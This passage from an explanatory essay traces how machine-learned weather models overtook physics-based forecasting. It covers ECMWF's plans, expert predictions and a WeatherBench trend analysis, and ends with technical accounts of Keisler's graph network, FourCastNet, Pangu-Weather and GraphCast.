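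ECMWF also expected machine learning to be integrated into its work by 2031 and to have improved predictions in many parts of the workflow. Scientists would use it as routinely as they now convert data from one grid to another, and nobody would be able to distinguish machine-learning specialists from other scientists, or tools that began as machine learning from other tools. Researchers would also know how to build conservation laws into networks. Much of this may well come true, but the vision is equally compatible with a 2031 in which learned models make most forecasts and one in which they only adjust the output of the IFS.

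### One project out of twenty-five

An appendix lists 25 machine-learning projects, including one to replace the whole model, called "Use of neural networks for forecast simulations". Its entry lists Dueben and Bauer's 2018 paper and WeatherBench as the progress to date, and exploring irregular grids with EPFL, a Swiss technical university, as the next step. The entry has no target date or mention of operational use.

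ECMWF thought other applications had the best chance of reaching operations within three years:

- processing observations, and calculating what a satellite would measure if the model's atmosphere were real (aim 2022)
- correcting the model's systematic errors during data assimilation (aim 2022)
- fast neural copies of existing parameterizations, such as those for radiation and for the drag that small atmospheric waves exert on the wind (aim 2023)
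- post-processing of ensembles, which was already in use
- scheduling jobs and spotting faults on the supercomputer

The order makes sense for an organisation that cannot risk a bad forecast, since each item is small and testable, and staff can remove it if it fails. The roadmap left room for larger projects. ECMWF was already testing networks with many millions of parameters that took in the three-dimensional state of the global atmosphere, to explore the limits of the method. The roadmap also warned that observations are sparse, uneven and hard to learn from, which made it a better guide on that point than the Jülich review.

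Managers commit to what they can deliver, so a plan may leave a project without a date only because nobody can promise it. In this case, ECMWF's later account shows that the omission did reflect what people believed. ECMWF writes that until 2022, it and other centres treated whole-model replacement as a "scientific playground" for new networks and not as a serious alternative for operations. The account is easier to believe because institutions seldom volunteer that they misjudged something.

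ECMWF changed course in the summer of 2023 with a four-year project in three strands. The first was the hybrid work recommended in the roadmap. The second was learned forecasting from analyses, which had been a single row in the roadmap's appendix, and it produced AIFS. The third was learning from observations.

The broader *ECMWF Strategy 2021–2030*, launched on the same day as the roadmap, has the same emphasis. ECMWF wrote that physical models of the Earth system would "naturally remain at the heart" of its science for ten years. Its main ambition was an ensemble on a 3–4 km grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. The outcomes listed for machine learning were more efficient data processing, better performance and uncertainty estimates within the existing model and assimilation system, and reference datasets for researchers. ECMWF renews its strategy every five years,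 and the next one, approved by its Council in December 2024, stresses the growing role of machine learning.

### Other expectations from the same years

*Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*, the introduction to the papers from the 2019 Oxford workshop, describes two uses of machine learning that are more modest than "hard AI", which replaces the whole model. "Medium AI" improves forecasts by using tools learned from observations or other data to correct the model's output or replace parts of the model. "Soft AI" copies an existing component with a faster neural network. Chantry and colleagues considered soft AI among the easiest gains available. A copy cannot be more accurate than the original, but the computing time it saves can be used to run the model on a finer grid.

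They also ranked the prospects of hard AI by lead time. They considered it promising for the next couple of hours, possible for a day or two ahead, difficult for the medium range, more likely to succeed for seasonal forecasts, and hardest of all for climate change. Palmer likewise thought AI was becoming competitive for seasonal forecasts, because the conventional ones were so poor that they were relatively easy to match.

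Learned models went on to become known for their medium-range forecasts. Their role in seasonal forecasting was less settled in 2025, when ECMWF called it a topic of active discussion, though other groups had produced skilful results. The experts seem to have judged difficulty mainly by how well existing models performed, but the number of training examples also mattered. Forty years contain thousands of medium-range forecasts but only forty winters, and Chantry and colleagues had themselves mentioned that seasonal prediction suffered from small training sets.

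Palmer's essay is more favourable to AI than the word "ever" suggests. Palmer wanted weather services to drop their regional models by 2030 and use AI to sharpen forecasts from global physics-based ensembles, run on a 1–3 km grid, "to postcode scales". Palmer also thought companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft could use their expertise to supply calibration software and forecasts for the next few hours. Technology companies went on to build global medium-range models, the one product for which Palmer thought AI would never be competitive.

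In *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate*, a working group from the Oxford workshop (Haupt, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) called post-processing the most mature use of AI in the field. Their modest standard for success was that major centres would make it a step in their forecasts. Like Bauer and colleagues, they feared that slower progress in chips would hold forecasts back, and they saw AI as a way to get more out of existing models with little extra computing. They went further in a passing suggestion that centres could run purely statistical forecasts alongside numerical ones if software learned how much weight to give each available forecast.

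Optimistic forecasts that can be checked are harder to find. The computing specialists at Oxford expected chips designed for deep learning to be the deciding factor, and ECMWF lists such hardware among the causes of AI's general rise. In August 2021, scientists from the Belgian and German weather services and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published a perspective article titled *Artificial Intelligence Revolutionises Weather Forecast, Climate Monitoring and Decadal Prediction*. The title uses the present tense, although no learned model beat the IFS until more than a year later, and it gives no score or date to test.

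Press coverage could make the same plans sound bolder. Insurance Journal framed its January 2021 report on the roadmap around the idea that AI would power the "next great breakthrough in weather forecasting". The article quotes Florence Rabier, ECMWF's Director-General, making a different claim, that AI is a "game-changer" for making data available and usable.

### What forecasts in prose cannot show

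None of these documents gives a probability that learned models would overtake NWP in the medium range by a certain year, and Chantry and colleagues did not report how many people at the Oxford workshop held each opinion. This limits what anyone can learn from the episode about expert judgement.

Suppose someone in early 2021 had put a number on a learned model beating HRES across most variables by the end of 2022. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

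$$\mathrm{BS} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. Since the event happened, a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.90 and a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. "Not inconceivable" and "difficult to envisage" could each mean 5 per cent or 40 per cent, so a reader cannot tell how badly the experts were surprised. Even with numerical forecasts, one event would provide little evidence about whether a forecaster's probabilities were generally too low, because judging that takes many questions.

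An expert's wording can also stay the same when their estimate changes. Someone who moved from 2 to 20 per cent between 2018 and 2021 would have been responding sensibly to the evidence, but might still have written "unlikely" both times. Experts can also agree on the wording while disagreeing about the odds, especially in a paper with eight or eleven authors, who need a sentence they can all accept.

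### Choosing forecasts with hindsight

Palmer's "ever" is easy to find in 2026, and collecting only such striking quotations would make it look as if nobody in the field saw the progress coming. The written record already overrepresents sceptics, because those at well-known institutions wrote reviews and strategies, while the Oxford optimists appear only as an unnamed group in someone else's summary. People who expected the method to work also had good reason to build it instead of writing essays about it.

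Hindsight also affects how people read a vague sentence. In the launch announcement, ECMWF (2021) quoted Dueben as saying that the roadmap would show how machine learning "fits into, benefits or replaces existing developments". A reader could accurately quote "replaces" as evidence that ECMWF foresaw what happened, or the undated row in the appendix as evidence that it did not.

One protection is to choose the sample by a rule unrelated to the outcome. The Royal Society issue that grew out of the Oxford workshop is a natural candidate. In that issue, the Jülich review left the question open, Chantry and colleagues doubted in their introduction that hard AI would win in the medium range, and Haupt and colleagues wrote about another use of AI. None of the three papers predicted that learned models would overtake NWP in the medium range within a few years. According to Chantry and colleagues,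 the new research in the issue was mostly about medium and soft AI, so the choice of projects is consistent with what the papers said.

People who attend a workshop on machine learning are probably more hopeful about it than the average meteorologist, and that bias makes this sample more useful. If even their papers contain no forecast that machine learning would soon overtake conventional models, the surprise of 2022 was real, and later writers did not create it by quoting the worst sceptics. The papers cannot show how many participants privately expected machine learning to overtake so soon.

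## What the WeatherBench scores showed before 2022

Nobody can score a verdict like "unlikely", but from early 2020 anyone could have used published results to make a numerical forecast of progress in machine-learned weather prediction. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) made this possible that February by providing a common dataset, a fixed scoring rule and a set of baselines. Three of its six authors, Dueben, Scher and Weyn, had each led one of the early attempts at a machine-learned weather forecast.

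### The benchmark

The data come from ERA5 for 1979 to 2018. On the full quarter-degree grid, a single level of the atmosphere takes up almost 700 GB over that period, which was too much for most researchers' hardware. Rasp and colleagues therefore put the data on three coarser grids and kept 13 of the 37 levels. The coarsest grid has 32 by 64 points, about 625 km apart at the equator. The dataset includes 14 weather variables, such as wind, humidity and cloud cover, plus fixed maps of features like terrain height.

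The main task was to forecast Z500 and the temperature at the 850 hPa level (about 1.5 km up) three and five days ahead. Developers could train on data up to the end of 2016, and the benchmark scored their forecasts for 2017 and 2018 on the coarsest grid. When Rasp and colleagues scored some of the baselines on finer grids, the results changed by less than 1 per cent.

WeatherBench measures error by calculating a latitude-weighted RMSE for each forecast and then averaging over all forecasts, so two forecasts with errors of 300 and 500 score 400. Averaging the squared errors before taking the root would give 412. The Z500 scores are in units of geopotential (m² s⁻²), which is height multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, so dividing by 9.81 converts them to metres. The IFS's five-day error of 334 is therefore about 34 m.

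*Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (Rasp and Thuerey, 2020) lists most of the scores below, including those of the network Weyn's group published in March 2020. The two regression and simple-network baselines come from the original WeatherBench paper.

| Forecast | Z500 error, 3 days | Z500 error, 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 1,075 | 1,075 |
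| Persistence | 936 | 1,033 |
| Average for the calendar week | 816 | 816 |
| Linear regression | 693 | 783 |
| Simple convolutional network (February 2020) | 626 | 757 |
| IFS on a grid of about 310 km ("T42") | 489 | 743 |
| Weyn's network (March 2020) | 373 | 611 |
| Rasp and Thuerey's best networks (August 2020) | 268 | 499 |
| IFS on a grid of about 210 km ("T63") | 268 | 463 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 |

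Rasp and colleagues called the two coarse IFS runs, T42 and T63, a "realistic target" because they needed about as much computing power as a learned model might. The operational forecast, by contrast, occupied 11,664 processor cores for an hour. But nobody had tuned the IFS for such coarse grids, and its parameterizations were designed for much finer ones. The two runs were therefore easier to beat than a physics-based model built for that resolution would have been.

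The "direct" version of the simple network, which predicts day five in a single step, was only slightly more accurate than the average for the time of year. When Rasp and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict six hours ahead and chained 20 of those steps together, the five-day error reached 1,559, much higher than the error for persistence.

### Where the gains came from

Weyn's group cut the five-day error from 757 to 611 by making several changes at once, described in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*. An ordinary latitude–longitude map stretches the polar regions, which is a problem for a convolutional network because it applies the same filters everywhere on the map. The group projected the globe onto the six faces of a cube, with 48 by 48 points on each, and trained one set of filters for the four faces around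 the equator and another for the two polar faces. Their network was a U-Net, a design that processes the map at several levels of detail and copies the fine detail past the coarse stages so that it isn't lost. They also trained on the errors over a whole day of steps, the change that had made long runs stable.

The network forecast four fields and received incoming sunlight, a land-sea map and terrain height as known inputs. It had about 700,000 weights. It was more accurate than the T42 run at every available lead time but less accurate than the T63 run. The group estimated that it was two to three days behind ECMWF's operational extended-range model. Their 2019 network had been more accurate than the long-term average for about five days, compared with about seven for the new network and more than nine for the operational model.

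Five months later, Rasp and Thuerey, then at the Technical University of Munich, instead used a Resnet, a deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Theirs had 19 blocks. It took in winds, humidity, temperature and geopotential at seven levels, along with several surface fields, at three successive times. They trained "direct" networks, one for each lead time, and "continuous" networks, which take the desired lead time as an extra input. Direct networks did better at three days and continuous ones at five.

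Rasp and Thuerey also pretrained the networks on 150 years of weather simulated by a climate model, in which storms grow and travel much as real ones do. They then fine-tuned the networks on ERA5 with a learning rate a hundred times smaller, so that the real data adjusted what the networks had learned without erasing it.

Rasp and Thuerey's continuous network had a five-day error of 545 when trained only on ERA5, and pretraining reduced it to 499. Pretraining therefore accounted for 46 of the 112 points by which they improved on Weyn's 611, and other changes accounted for the remaining 66. A network trained only on the simulation scored 548, almost the same as the one trained only on ERA5. Rasp and Thuerey thought pretraining helped by reducing overfitting, in which a network memorises particular outcomes in its training data. At longer lead times, similar starting maps lead to a wider range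 of outcomes, so the network needs more examples to learn their average.

The first 66 points somewhat overstate the progress, because the networks had different tasks. Weyn's network forecast step by step, so it had to predict every field it needed for the next step, and its errors fed back into its input. Rasp and Thuerey's networks only had to predict the scored fields at one chosen time. When Rasp and Thuerey ran their design step by step, its errors grew with each step. The models that overtook the IFS in 2022 also forecast step by step, so in this respect Weyn's network was closer to them despite its worse score.

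### What these researchers expected next

Rasp and Thuerey wrote that a large gap to the best physics-based models remained and was "unlikely to be closed with a purely data-driven approach" because there was too little training data. In announcing the work, the Technical University of Munich wrote that it would be "very difficult to increase the performance only with the data" then available.

The researchers ran a limited test of network size, training networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels (the number of filters in each layer). Each doubling roughly quadrupled the number of weights. Bigger networks forecast better, but the gains shrank and overfitting grew. They inferred that the amount of data probably limits how good the forecasts can get. They also checked which inputs a forecast depended on. On average, the pattern made physical sense, with the temperature over London depending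 on conditions to the west, and further west for longer lead times. But some individual three-day forecasts for London were sensitive to conditions as far away as Hawaii, much further than a disturbance should travel in that time. They interpreted this as another symptom of overfitting.

In another experiment, however, Rasp and Thuerey found that finer input improved forecasts of large-scale weather too. Networks trained on grids two and four times coarser did worse, even when they scored every network on the coarsest grid. They left open whether this would continue on finer grids, and noted that some recent work had found larger networks improving despite overfitting. They thought pretraining on the most detailed climate simulations would greatly increase skill. But they considered it unlikely that enough data existed at the 10 km scale of operational models, and cited Palmer's argument.

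The ceiling that Rasp and Thuerey saw with "the data then available" may have been real for networks on their coarse grid, but it was not the limit of what networks could learn from ERA5. They had trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, and Pangu-Weather trained on only two more years, 1979 to 2017, according to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). The additional information came mostly from the finer grid. A quarter-degree map, which ERA5 already contained, has about 500 times as many points as the 32-by-64 one. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) later concluded that scaling up a general-purpose model is enough for state-of-the-art medium-range forecasts.

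Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington and a co-author of Weyn's papers, was more hopeful, though mainly about speed. In a workshop abstract on the 2020 network, Durran, Weyn and Caruana wrote that it "remains to be seen" how more advanced learned models would compare with NWP. They thought the network was attractive for large ensembles because it ran roughly a thousand times faster than the T63 version of the IFS. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (Weyn, 2021) described a 320-member ensemble that produced a six-week forecast in three seconds. The ensemble was modestly worse than ECMWF's at four to six weeks and further behind at shorter lead times.

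In October 2021 Durran gave a talk titled *Can Deep Learning Replace Current Numerical Weather Prediction Models?* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2021). One argument was that NWP is less purely physical than its reputation suggests, because modellers judge parameterizations by how well they work. A network could learn the motion of the air and the effects of clouds together. In April 2022, *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2022) presented a few variables on a coarse grid as "a starting point". The slides compared the six layers of data in their model with the 819 in ECMWF's, and suggested that NWP probably carries more detail than it needs to describe the state of the atmosphere.

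The change of title is weak evidence that Durran's estimate had changed. Both talks show the same ensemble, with charts that mark a three-day lag behind ECMWF in the medium range, and both open their conclusions with the same sentence about the potential to "revolutionize weather forecasting". Neither gives a date. Still, Durran treated replacement as a goal worth working toward while the scores were poor, and explained why the gap might be due to the model's deliberately small size. According to *Boosting weather prediction with machine learning* (Stanley, 2020), the WeatherBench team had the more modest hope that the benchmark would lead to methods that supplement traditional ones.

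### A trend line through three points

Suppose someone at the end of 2021 had tried to date the crossing from the scores alone. The simplest method assumes that the error E falls by a constant percentage each month, which makes its logarithm a straight line in time:

$$\ln E(t) = a + b\,t$$

Three learned models had set successive records on the benchmark for five-day Z500. Counting months from February 2020, they are the simple network (month 0, error 757), Weyn's network (month 1, 611) and Rasp and Thuerey's (month 6, 499). The logarithms are 6.629, 6.415 and 6.213. The average month is 2.33 and the average logarithm 6.419. The least-squares slope is

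$$b = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(\ln E-\overline{\ln E})}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2} = \frac{-1.242}{20.67} = -0.0601$$

This means the error falls by about 6 per cent a month. The intercept a is 6.419 + 0.0601 × 2.33 = 6.559. The target is the operational IFS error of 334, whose logarithm is 5.811, so the line reaches it at

$$t^{*} = \frac{6.559-5.811}{0.0601} \approx 12.4 \text{ months}$$

The line reaches HRES's error in February 2021, 21 months before the Pangu-Weather paper reported beating HRES in November 2022. That date was already wrong when our imagined forecaster calculated it. By December 2021 the line implied an error of 188, but the lowest error was still 499. The only new result on the benchmark that year, from a network by Clare and colleagues that also estimated uncertainty, was 627.

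The lack of a new record is also information, and one crude way to include it is to add a fourth point, the record as it stood in December 2021 (month 22). The table gives the crossing dates with and without that point, for both lead times, and for straight lines fitted to the errors and to their logarithms.

| Fit | Three records only | With the unbroken record of December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Five days, logarithm | February 2021 | February 2024 |
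| Five days, error itself | December 2020 | April 2023 |
| Three days, logarithm | December 2020 | May 2023 |
| Three days, error itself | October 2020 | July 2022 |

The dates in the right-hand column fall on either side of the true one, but that is partly luck. Including the simple network is debatable, because it was never a serious attempt and its creators described it as a starting point for better ones. Leaving it out of the five-day logarithmic fit moves the crossing by more than two years, from February 2024 to April 2026.

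The four dates in the left-hand column, by contrast, lie within four months of one another, but this is because the fits share the same three results from one six-month burst, so the agreement is not evidence of precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-day slope runs from −0.37 to +0.25 a month, so the data do not rule out rising errors. The formula for that interval also assumes independent random scatter, which a series of records does not have.

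WeatherBench also made the IFS slightly too easy to beat, because it scored IFS forecasts against ERA5. The IFS starts from a different analysis, so its forecasts already had an error at lead time zero. The 2023 update by Rasp and colleagues therefore compares the IFS with its own analysis. This correction is largest at short lead times, and it would have delayed the point at which machine-learned models overtook the IFS.

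Learned models had cut the five-day error by a third in six months, and the best of them now roughly matched an IFS on a 210 km grid. At three days, interpolating between the IFS scores puts Rasp and Thuerey's network about 1.3 days of lead time behind the operational forecast. NWP usually gains a day per decade, so the gap equals some 13 years of progress. A careful reader could not have predicted from these scores that learned models would catch up in 2022, because any date from then to the end of the decade fitted the numbers. But they should have given a substantial probability, perhaps one in four, to this happening within two years, and they had no reason from the scores to think it would never happen.

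How much the quiet year should have lowered that figure depends on why it was quiet. The record stood largely because few people were trying to beat it. Rasp and Thuerey had trained each network in about a day on one consumer graphics card, Weyn's group had needed two to three days on a single data-centre chip, and no one had yet used a large cluster on the full ERA5 grid. The quiet year would have been good evidence of a ceiling if several well-equipped groups had tried and failed. A trend line in calendar time doesn't account for how much effort went into improving the scores.

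### What coarse grids and few variables hid

The early scores reflected both the ability of neural networks to learn weather and the amount of information that researchers gave them. Weyn's network stepped forward eight layers of data, four fields at each of two times. Even the T42 run of the IFS had 187 layers, not counting moisture and clouds. The group was surprised that its network beat the T42 run at all with such a small description of the atmosphere. Given that the network had no wind or humidity data, its March 2020 result was more impressive than its place in the table suggests.

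A later small model from Durran's group forecasts seven variables on a mesh of about 110 km and is only one day behind the state of the art. Better design and a finer mesh removed much of the old lag of two to three days, so that lag was not an unavoidable result of using few variables.

The gap between learned models and the IFS also depended on the variable. In August 2020 the lowest error from a learned model was 49 per cent above that of the operational IFS for Z500 at five days, but only 8 per cent above it for the air temperature two metres above the ground. Rasp and Thuerey warned against reading much into the smaller gap. A 625 km grid cell blurs coasts and mountains, and nobody had corrected the IFS's systematic errors, as a weather service would before issuing a temperature forecast. A network learns such corrections during training.

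The networks already scored better on rainfall than the IFS, the world's leading forecast. Their lowest errors were 2.03 mm at three days and 2.30 mm at five, against 2.36 and 2.59 mm for the IFS. But the average for the calendar week scored 2.32 mm, so a table of past averages also beat the IFS at three days. RMSE favours blurred forecasts, and blurring harms rainfall forecasts most. Rasp and Thuerey's five-day forecasts contained no extreme rainfall at all. Anyone who dated the networks' overtaking of the IFS by the first variable on which they scored better would have put it in 2020.

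Rasp and colleagues left extremes out of the benchmark to keep the problem simple, and they included no score for probabilistic forecasts. *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) called this lack of a score a shortcoming, because virtually every forecasting centre runs ensembles. Falling Z500 error could therefore show that learned models were catching up on large-scale flow, but it gave little indication of how well they would predict floods or estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts.

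## The four models of 2022 that caught up with and passed the physics-based forecast

In February 2022, after a year in which no learned model had set a new record on five-day Z500, two models appeared that came close to the IFS for at least the first few days of the forecast. Two more overtook it before the end of the year. All four were trained on ERA5 and made their forecasts step by step. They differed mainly in how they moved information around the globe within each step, and the amount of computing needed to train them varied enormously.

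### A graph network built by one person

*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) described a model that predicts six variables at 13 heights on a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator). Each predicted weather state contains about 5 million numbers, 50 to 2,000 times as many as the networks of Weyn's group and of Rasp and Thuerey had predicted.

The network treats the globe as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each node holds 256 numbers that summarise the local weather. In one round of "message passing", a small neural network f computes a message for every edge, and another, g, updates every node from its old numbers and the sum of the incoming messages:

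$$e'_{sr} = f(e_{sr}, v_s, v_r), \qquad v'_r = g\Big(v_r, \sum_s e'_{sr}\Big)$$

Here v_s and v_r are the sending and receiving nodes, and e_sr describes the edge between them, including their relative positions. The model uses the same f and g everywhere on the globe, so data from a front over one ocean helps train the forecast for every other ocean.

A six-hour step has three stages. An encoder gathers the data from 65,160 grid points onto 5,882 nodes, spaced evenly about 330 km apart so they don't crowd together at the poles. Nine rounds of message passing then let a signal travel roughly 3,000 km. Finally, a decoder spreads the result back over the grid as a predicted change, which the model adds to the starting state.

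Keisler trained the network to minimise squared error after dividing each variable by the typical size of its change over three hours, and counted this scaling among the most important design choices. Temperature differs far more between the tropics and the poles than it changes in three hours at any one place, so an error that is small relative to the global range can be large relative to a three-hour change. The network has 6.7 million weights and trained for five and a half days on a single A100, NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processor, at a cost of about $370.

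Over 2020, the model generally did better than the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American model, and slightly worse than ECMWF's. An ERA5 state can contain observations made up to 12 hours after the forecast's nominal start, so for the comparison Keisler treated a five-day forecast as if it looked only 4.75 days ahead. The scores also ignore detail too fine for the one-degree grid. Runs stayed stable for about six days before hexagonal patterns began to form. That stability somewhat surprised Keisler, since nothing enforced conservation laws.

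### FourCastNet

The other February model, *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), came from 13 researchers at NVIDIA, a US national laboratory and four universities. It used the full quarter-degree ERA5 grid, with points about 28 km apart. That grid is eight times finer in each direction than the one Weyn's 2020 network used. *FourCastNet* described the atmosphere with only 20 variables, most of them at the surface or at three pressure levels.

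FourCastNet is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It divides the map into patches. If each patch is 8 by 8 points, there are 16,200 patches, and an ordinary transformer would compare every patch with every other, about 262 million pairs in each layer. FourCastNet avoids these comparisons by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves of different lengths. A small neural network adjusts the strength of each wave, a threshold sets the weakest to zero, and the reverse transform turns the waves back into a map. Each wave spans the globe, so changing one affects the whole map at once, and the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of patches.

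The network first learned to predict six hours ahead from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. It then trained on pairs of steps, with the errors of both added together. A separate network estimated rainfall from the other variables. All the training took about 16 hours on 64 A100s and used roughly as much energy as one ten-day IFS ensemble forecast.

Pathak and colleagues reported scores comparable to the IFS for up to three days and worse scores for the rest of the week. For the first two days, FourCastNet did better than the IFS on some scores for rain, wind and temperature. Pathak and colleagues also wrote of data-driven models "complementing and eventually replacing NWP". This is one of the few written predictions of replacement made before it looked close, though it gives no date. In August, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in a second paper titled *FourCastNet*, cut the training time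 to 67 minutes using 3,072 graphics processors at Jülich. They described the model's accuracy as "approaching" the state of the art.

### Pangu-Weather

In November six researchers at Huawei's cloud-computing company reported the first clear win over an operational IFS forecast (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Pangu-Weather*). They thought earlier networks had lost accuracy by treating the atmosphere as separate flat maps and by running too many steps.

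Their network keeps height as a dimension of its own. It takes in five variables at 13 levels and four at the surface, on the quarter-degree grid, and cuts the air into blocks two levels deep and four grid points on each side. It then groups up to 144 neighbouring blocks into a window and applies "attention" inside it:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + B\right)V$$

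The network computes three lists of D numbers, Q, K and V, from each block. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant the blocks are to one another. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of V. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next, so information can cross their borders.

The term B adjusts the scores for position. In the image-recognition network that Bi and colleagues adapted, B depends only on how far apart two blocks are in the picture. They made it depend on latitude and height too, because grid cells shrink towards the poles. This gave the first layer more than 500 times as many position weights, but training went faster.

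They trained four such networks on hourly data from 1979 to 2017, one each for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Each took about 16 days to train on 192 V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and all four were still improving when the computing budget ran out. The table gives RMSE for 2018. Bi and colleagues took FourCastNet's scores from the charts in its paper.

| Variable and lead time | Operational IFS | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
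|---|---|---|---|
| Z500, 5 days (m² s⁻²) | 333.7 | 484.5 | 296.7 |
| Temperature at 2 m, 3 days (°C) | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Temperature at 2 m, 5 days (°C) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| West–east wind at 10 m, 3 days (m/s) | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.61 |
| West–east wind at 10 m, 5 days (m/s) | 2.90 | 3.41 | 2.53 |

Pangu-Weather's advantage was 10 to 15 hours of lead time for Z500 and the temperature at 850 hPa. NWP usually gains a day per decade, so that is four to six years of progress. Bi and colleagues quoted the Jülich review's sentence about "fundamental breakthroughs" and replied that the breakthrough had come much earlier than its authors thought.

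The IFS scores in this table come from a public archive of forecasts, not from HRES. According to Pathak and colleagues, ECMWF computed the archived forecasts on an 18 km grid, twice as coarse as that of HRES. Bi and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather with HRES only on the tracks of 88 tropical cyclones. After three days, Pangu-Weather's average position error was 120 km, against 162 km for HRES. This result dates the overtaking to November 2022, when a learned model beat the best physics-based forecast on a stated score. The first paper to report a model beating HRES across many variables came a few weeks later.

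### GraphCast

That paper, *GraphCast* by Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), had 18 authors, 16 at DeepMind and two at Google Research. Their model has the same encoder, message passing and decoder structure as Keisler's but is much larger. It takes in two weather states six hours apart and predicts the next. Each point on the quarter-degree grid has 227 values, for six variables at each of 37 levels and five more at the surface, so a full state has 236 million values.

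Message passing carries information a shorter distance per round on a finer mesh. GraphCast's mesh has 40,962 nodes about 120 km apart, so a signal moving only between neighbours would travel less than 2,000 km in 16 rounds. Lam and colleagues solved this problem with a "multi-mesh". They started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and split every triangle into four, six times over. They kept the edges from every coarser mesh along with the finest ones. The longest edges span about 7,000 km, so a signal can cross an ocean in one round.

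The loss for a single step is, in simplified form,

$$L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, w_j\, s_j\,(\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij})^2$$

where i runs over the G grid points and j over the 227 values at each. The factor a is the area of the grid cell, and s is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour change. If temperature at some level typically changes by 2 °C in six hours and humidity by 0.5 g/kg, then misses of 2 °C and 0.5 g/kg count equally. The weight w is proportional to air pressure, so an error at 500 hPa counts ten times as much as one at 50 hPa.

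The network has 36.7 million weights, far fewer than the 256 million across Pangu-Weather's four networks. Training on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The trained network produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU.

Lam and colleagues also compared their model with HRES more carefully. At midnight and noon UTC, when Bi and colleagues had started Pangu-Weather, an ERA5 state includes observations made up to nine hours later, while the state HRES starts from includes only those made up to three hours later. If an hour of extra observations were worth an hour of lead time, this six-hour difference would account for about half of Pangu-Weather's advantage. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when the limit is three hours for both. GraphCast did visibly better when started at midnight and noon, even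 at long lead times, which confirms that the extra observations helped. ECMWF's 2023 test of Pangu-Weather removed the six-hour difference.

### The 1,380 targets

The paper's best-known result is that GraphCast beat HRES on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets, meaning that it had the lower average RMSE over 2018. The difference was statistically significant on 89.9 per cent of the targets. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature at 850 hPa three days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored five variables at 13 levels and four near the surface, which makes 69 combinations, at each of 20 lead times, every 12 hours out to ten days.

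That leaves about 140 targets without a significant win. The paper's percentages for subsets of the levels show that these include at least 99 of the 100 targets at 50 hPa, some 20 km up, and 36 or 37 of the 100 at 100 hPa, about 16 km up. Only three or four come from the other 1,180 targets, one of them the temperature two metres above the ground at 12 hours, where HRES was slightly better. GraphCast therefore fell short almost entirely in and near the stratosphere, above most of the weather that people notice. This may be because levels at 50 hPa and higher up had less than 1 per cent of the total weight in the loss, though Lam and colleagues call the weakness poorly understood.

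The 90 per cent figure depends on which targets are counted. Leaving out the top two levels raises it to 99.7 per cent, and adding more of the stratosphere would have lowered it. Results on neighbouring targets are also correlated, so the 1,380 targets amount to far fewer independent tests. The list omits rain because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases. The size of the margin is more informative. GraphCast's RMSE on Z500 was 7 to 14 per cent lower than that of HRES across the ten days. GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2 per cent of the 252 targets that Bi and colleagues had reported.

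### Keeping errors from piling up

A model with six-hour steps needs 28 of them for a week's forecast, and from the second step on its input is its own slightly wrong output. A network that has trained only on real ERA5 states has never seen input of that kind. Training on chains of steps gives it practice. The loss becomes

$$L_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big\lVert \mathcal{M}_\theta^{\,k}(X_0) - X_k\big\rVert^2$$

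where the superscript k means applying the network k times to the starting state X₀. With N = 1 this is ordinary training. With N = 12 the network runs unaided for three days and the error at every step counts, so a small mistake at hour 6 that grows into a large one by hour 72 costs it dearly.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast with 300,000 updates on single forecast steps, then another 11,000 on chains that grew from 2 to 12 steps. They also tested versions trained only on shorter chains. These tended to be more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones, so chained training improved the later days partly at the expense of the first. It also encourages the smoother forecasts that later critics examined. Keisler also trained on up to 12 steps, but found that using four throughout gave only slightly worse results.

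The method takes a lot of memory because the computer must keep the intermediate results of every step to adjust the weights. Bi and colleagues objected that even two-step training doubles the memory and so forces developers to use a smaller network. They reduced the number of steps instead. In a trial on one month of data, errors over a week grew fastest with the one-hour network, which needs 168 steps, and slowest with the 24-hour network, which needs seven. Pangu-Weather therefore uses the longest steps that fit. For a 23-hour forecast, it takes three steps of six hours, one of three hours and two of one hour.

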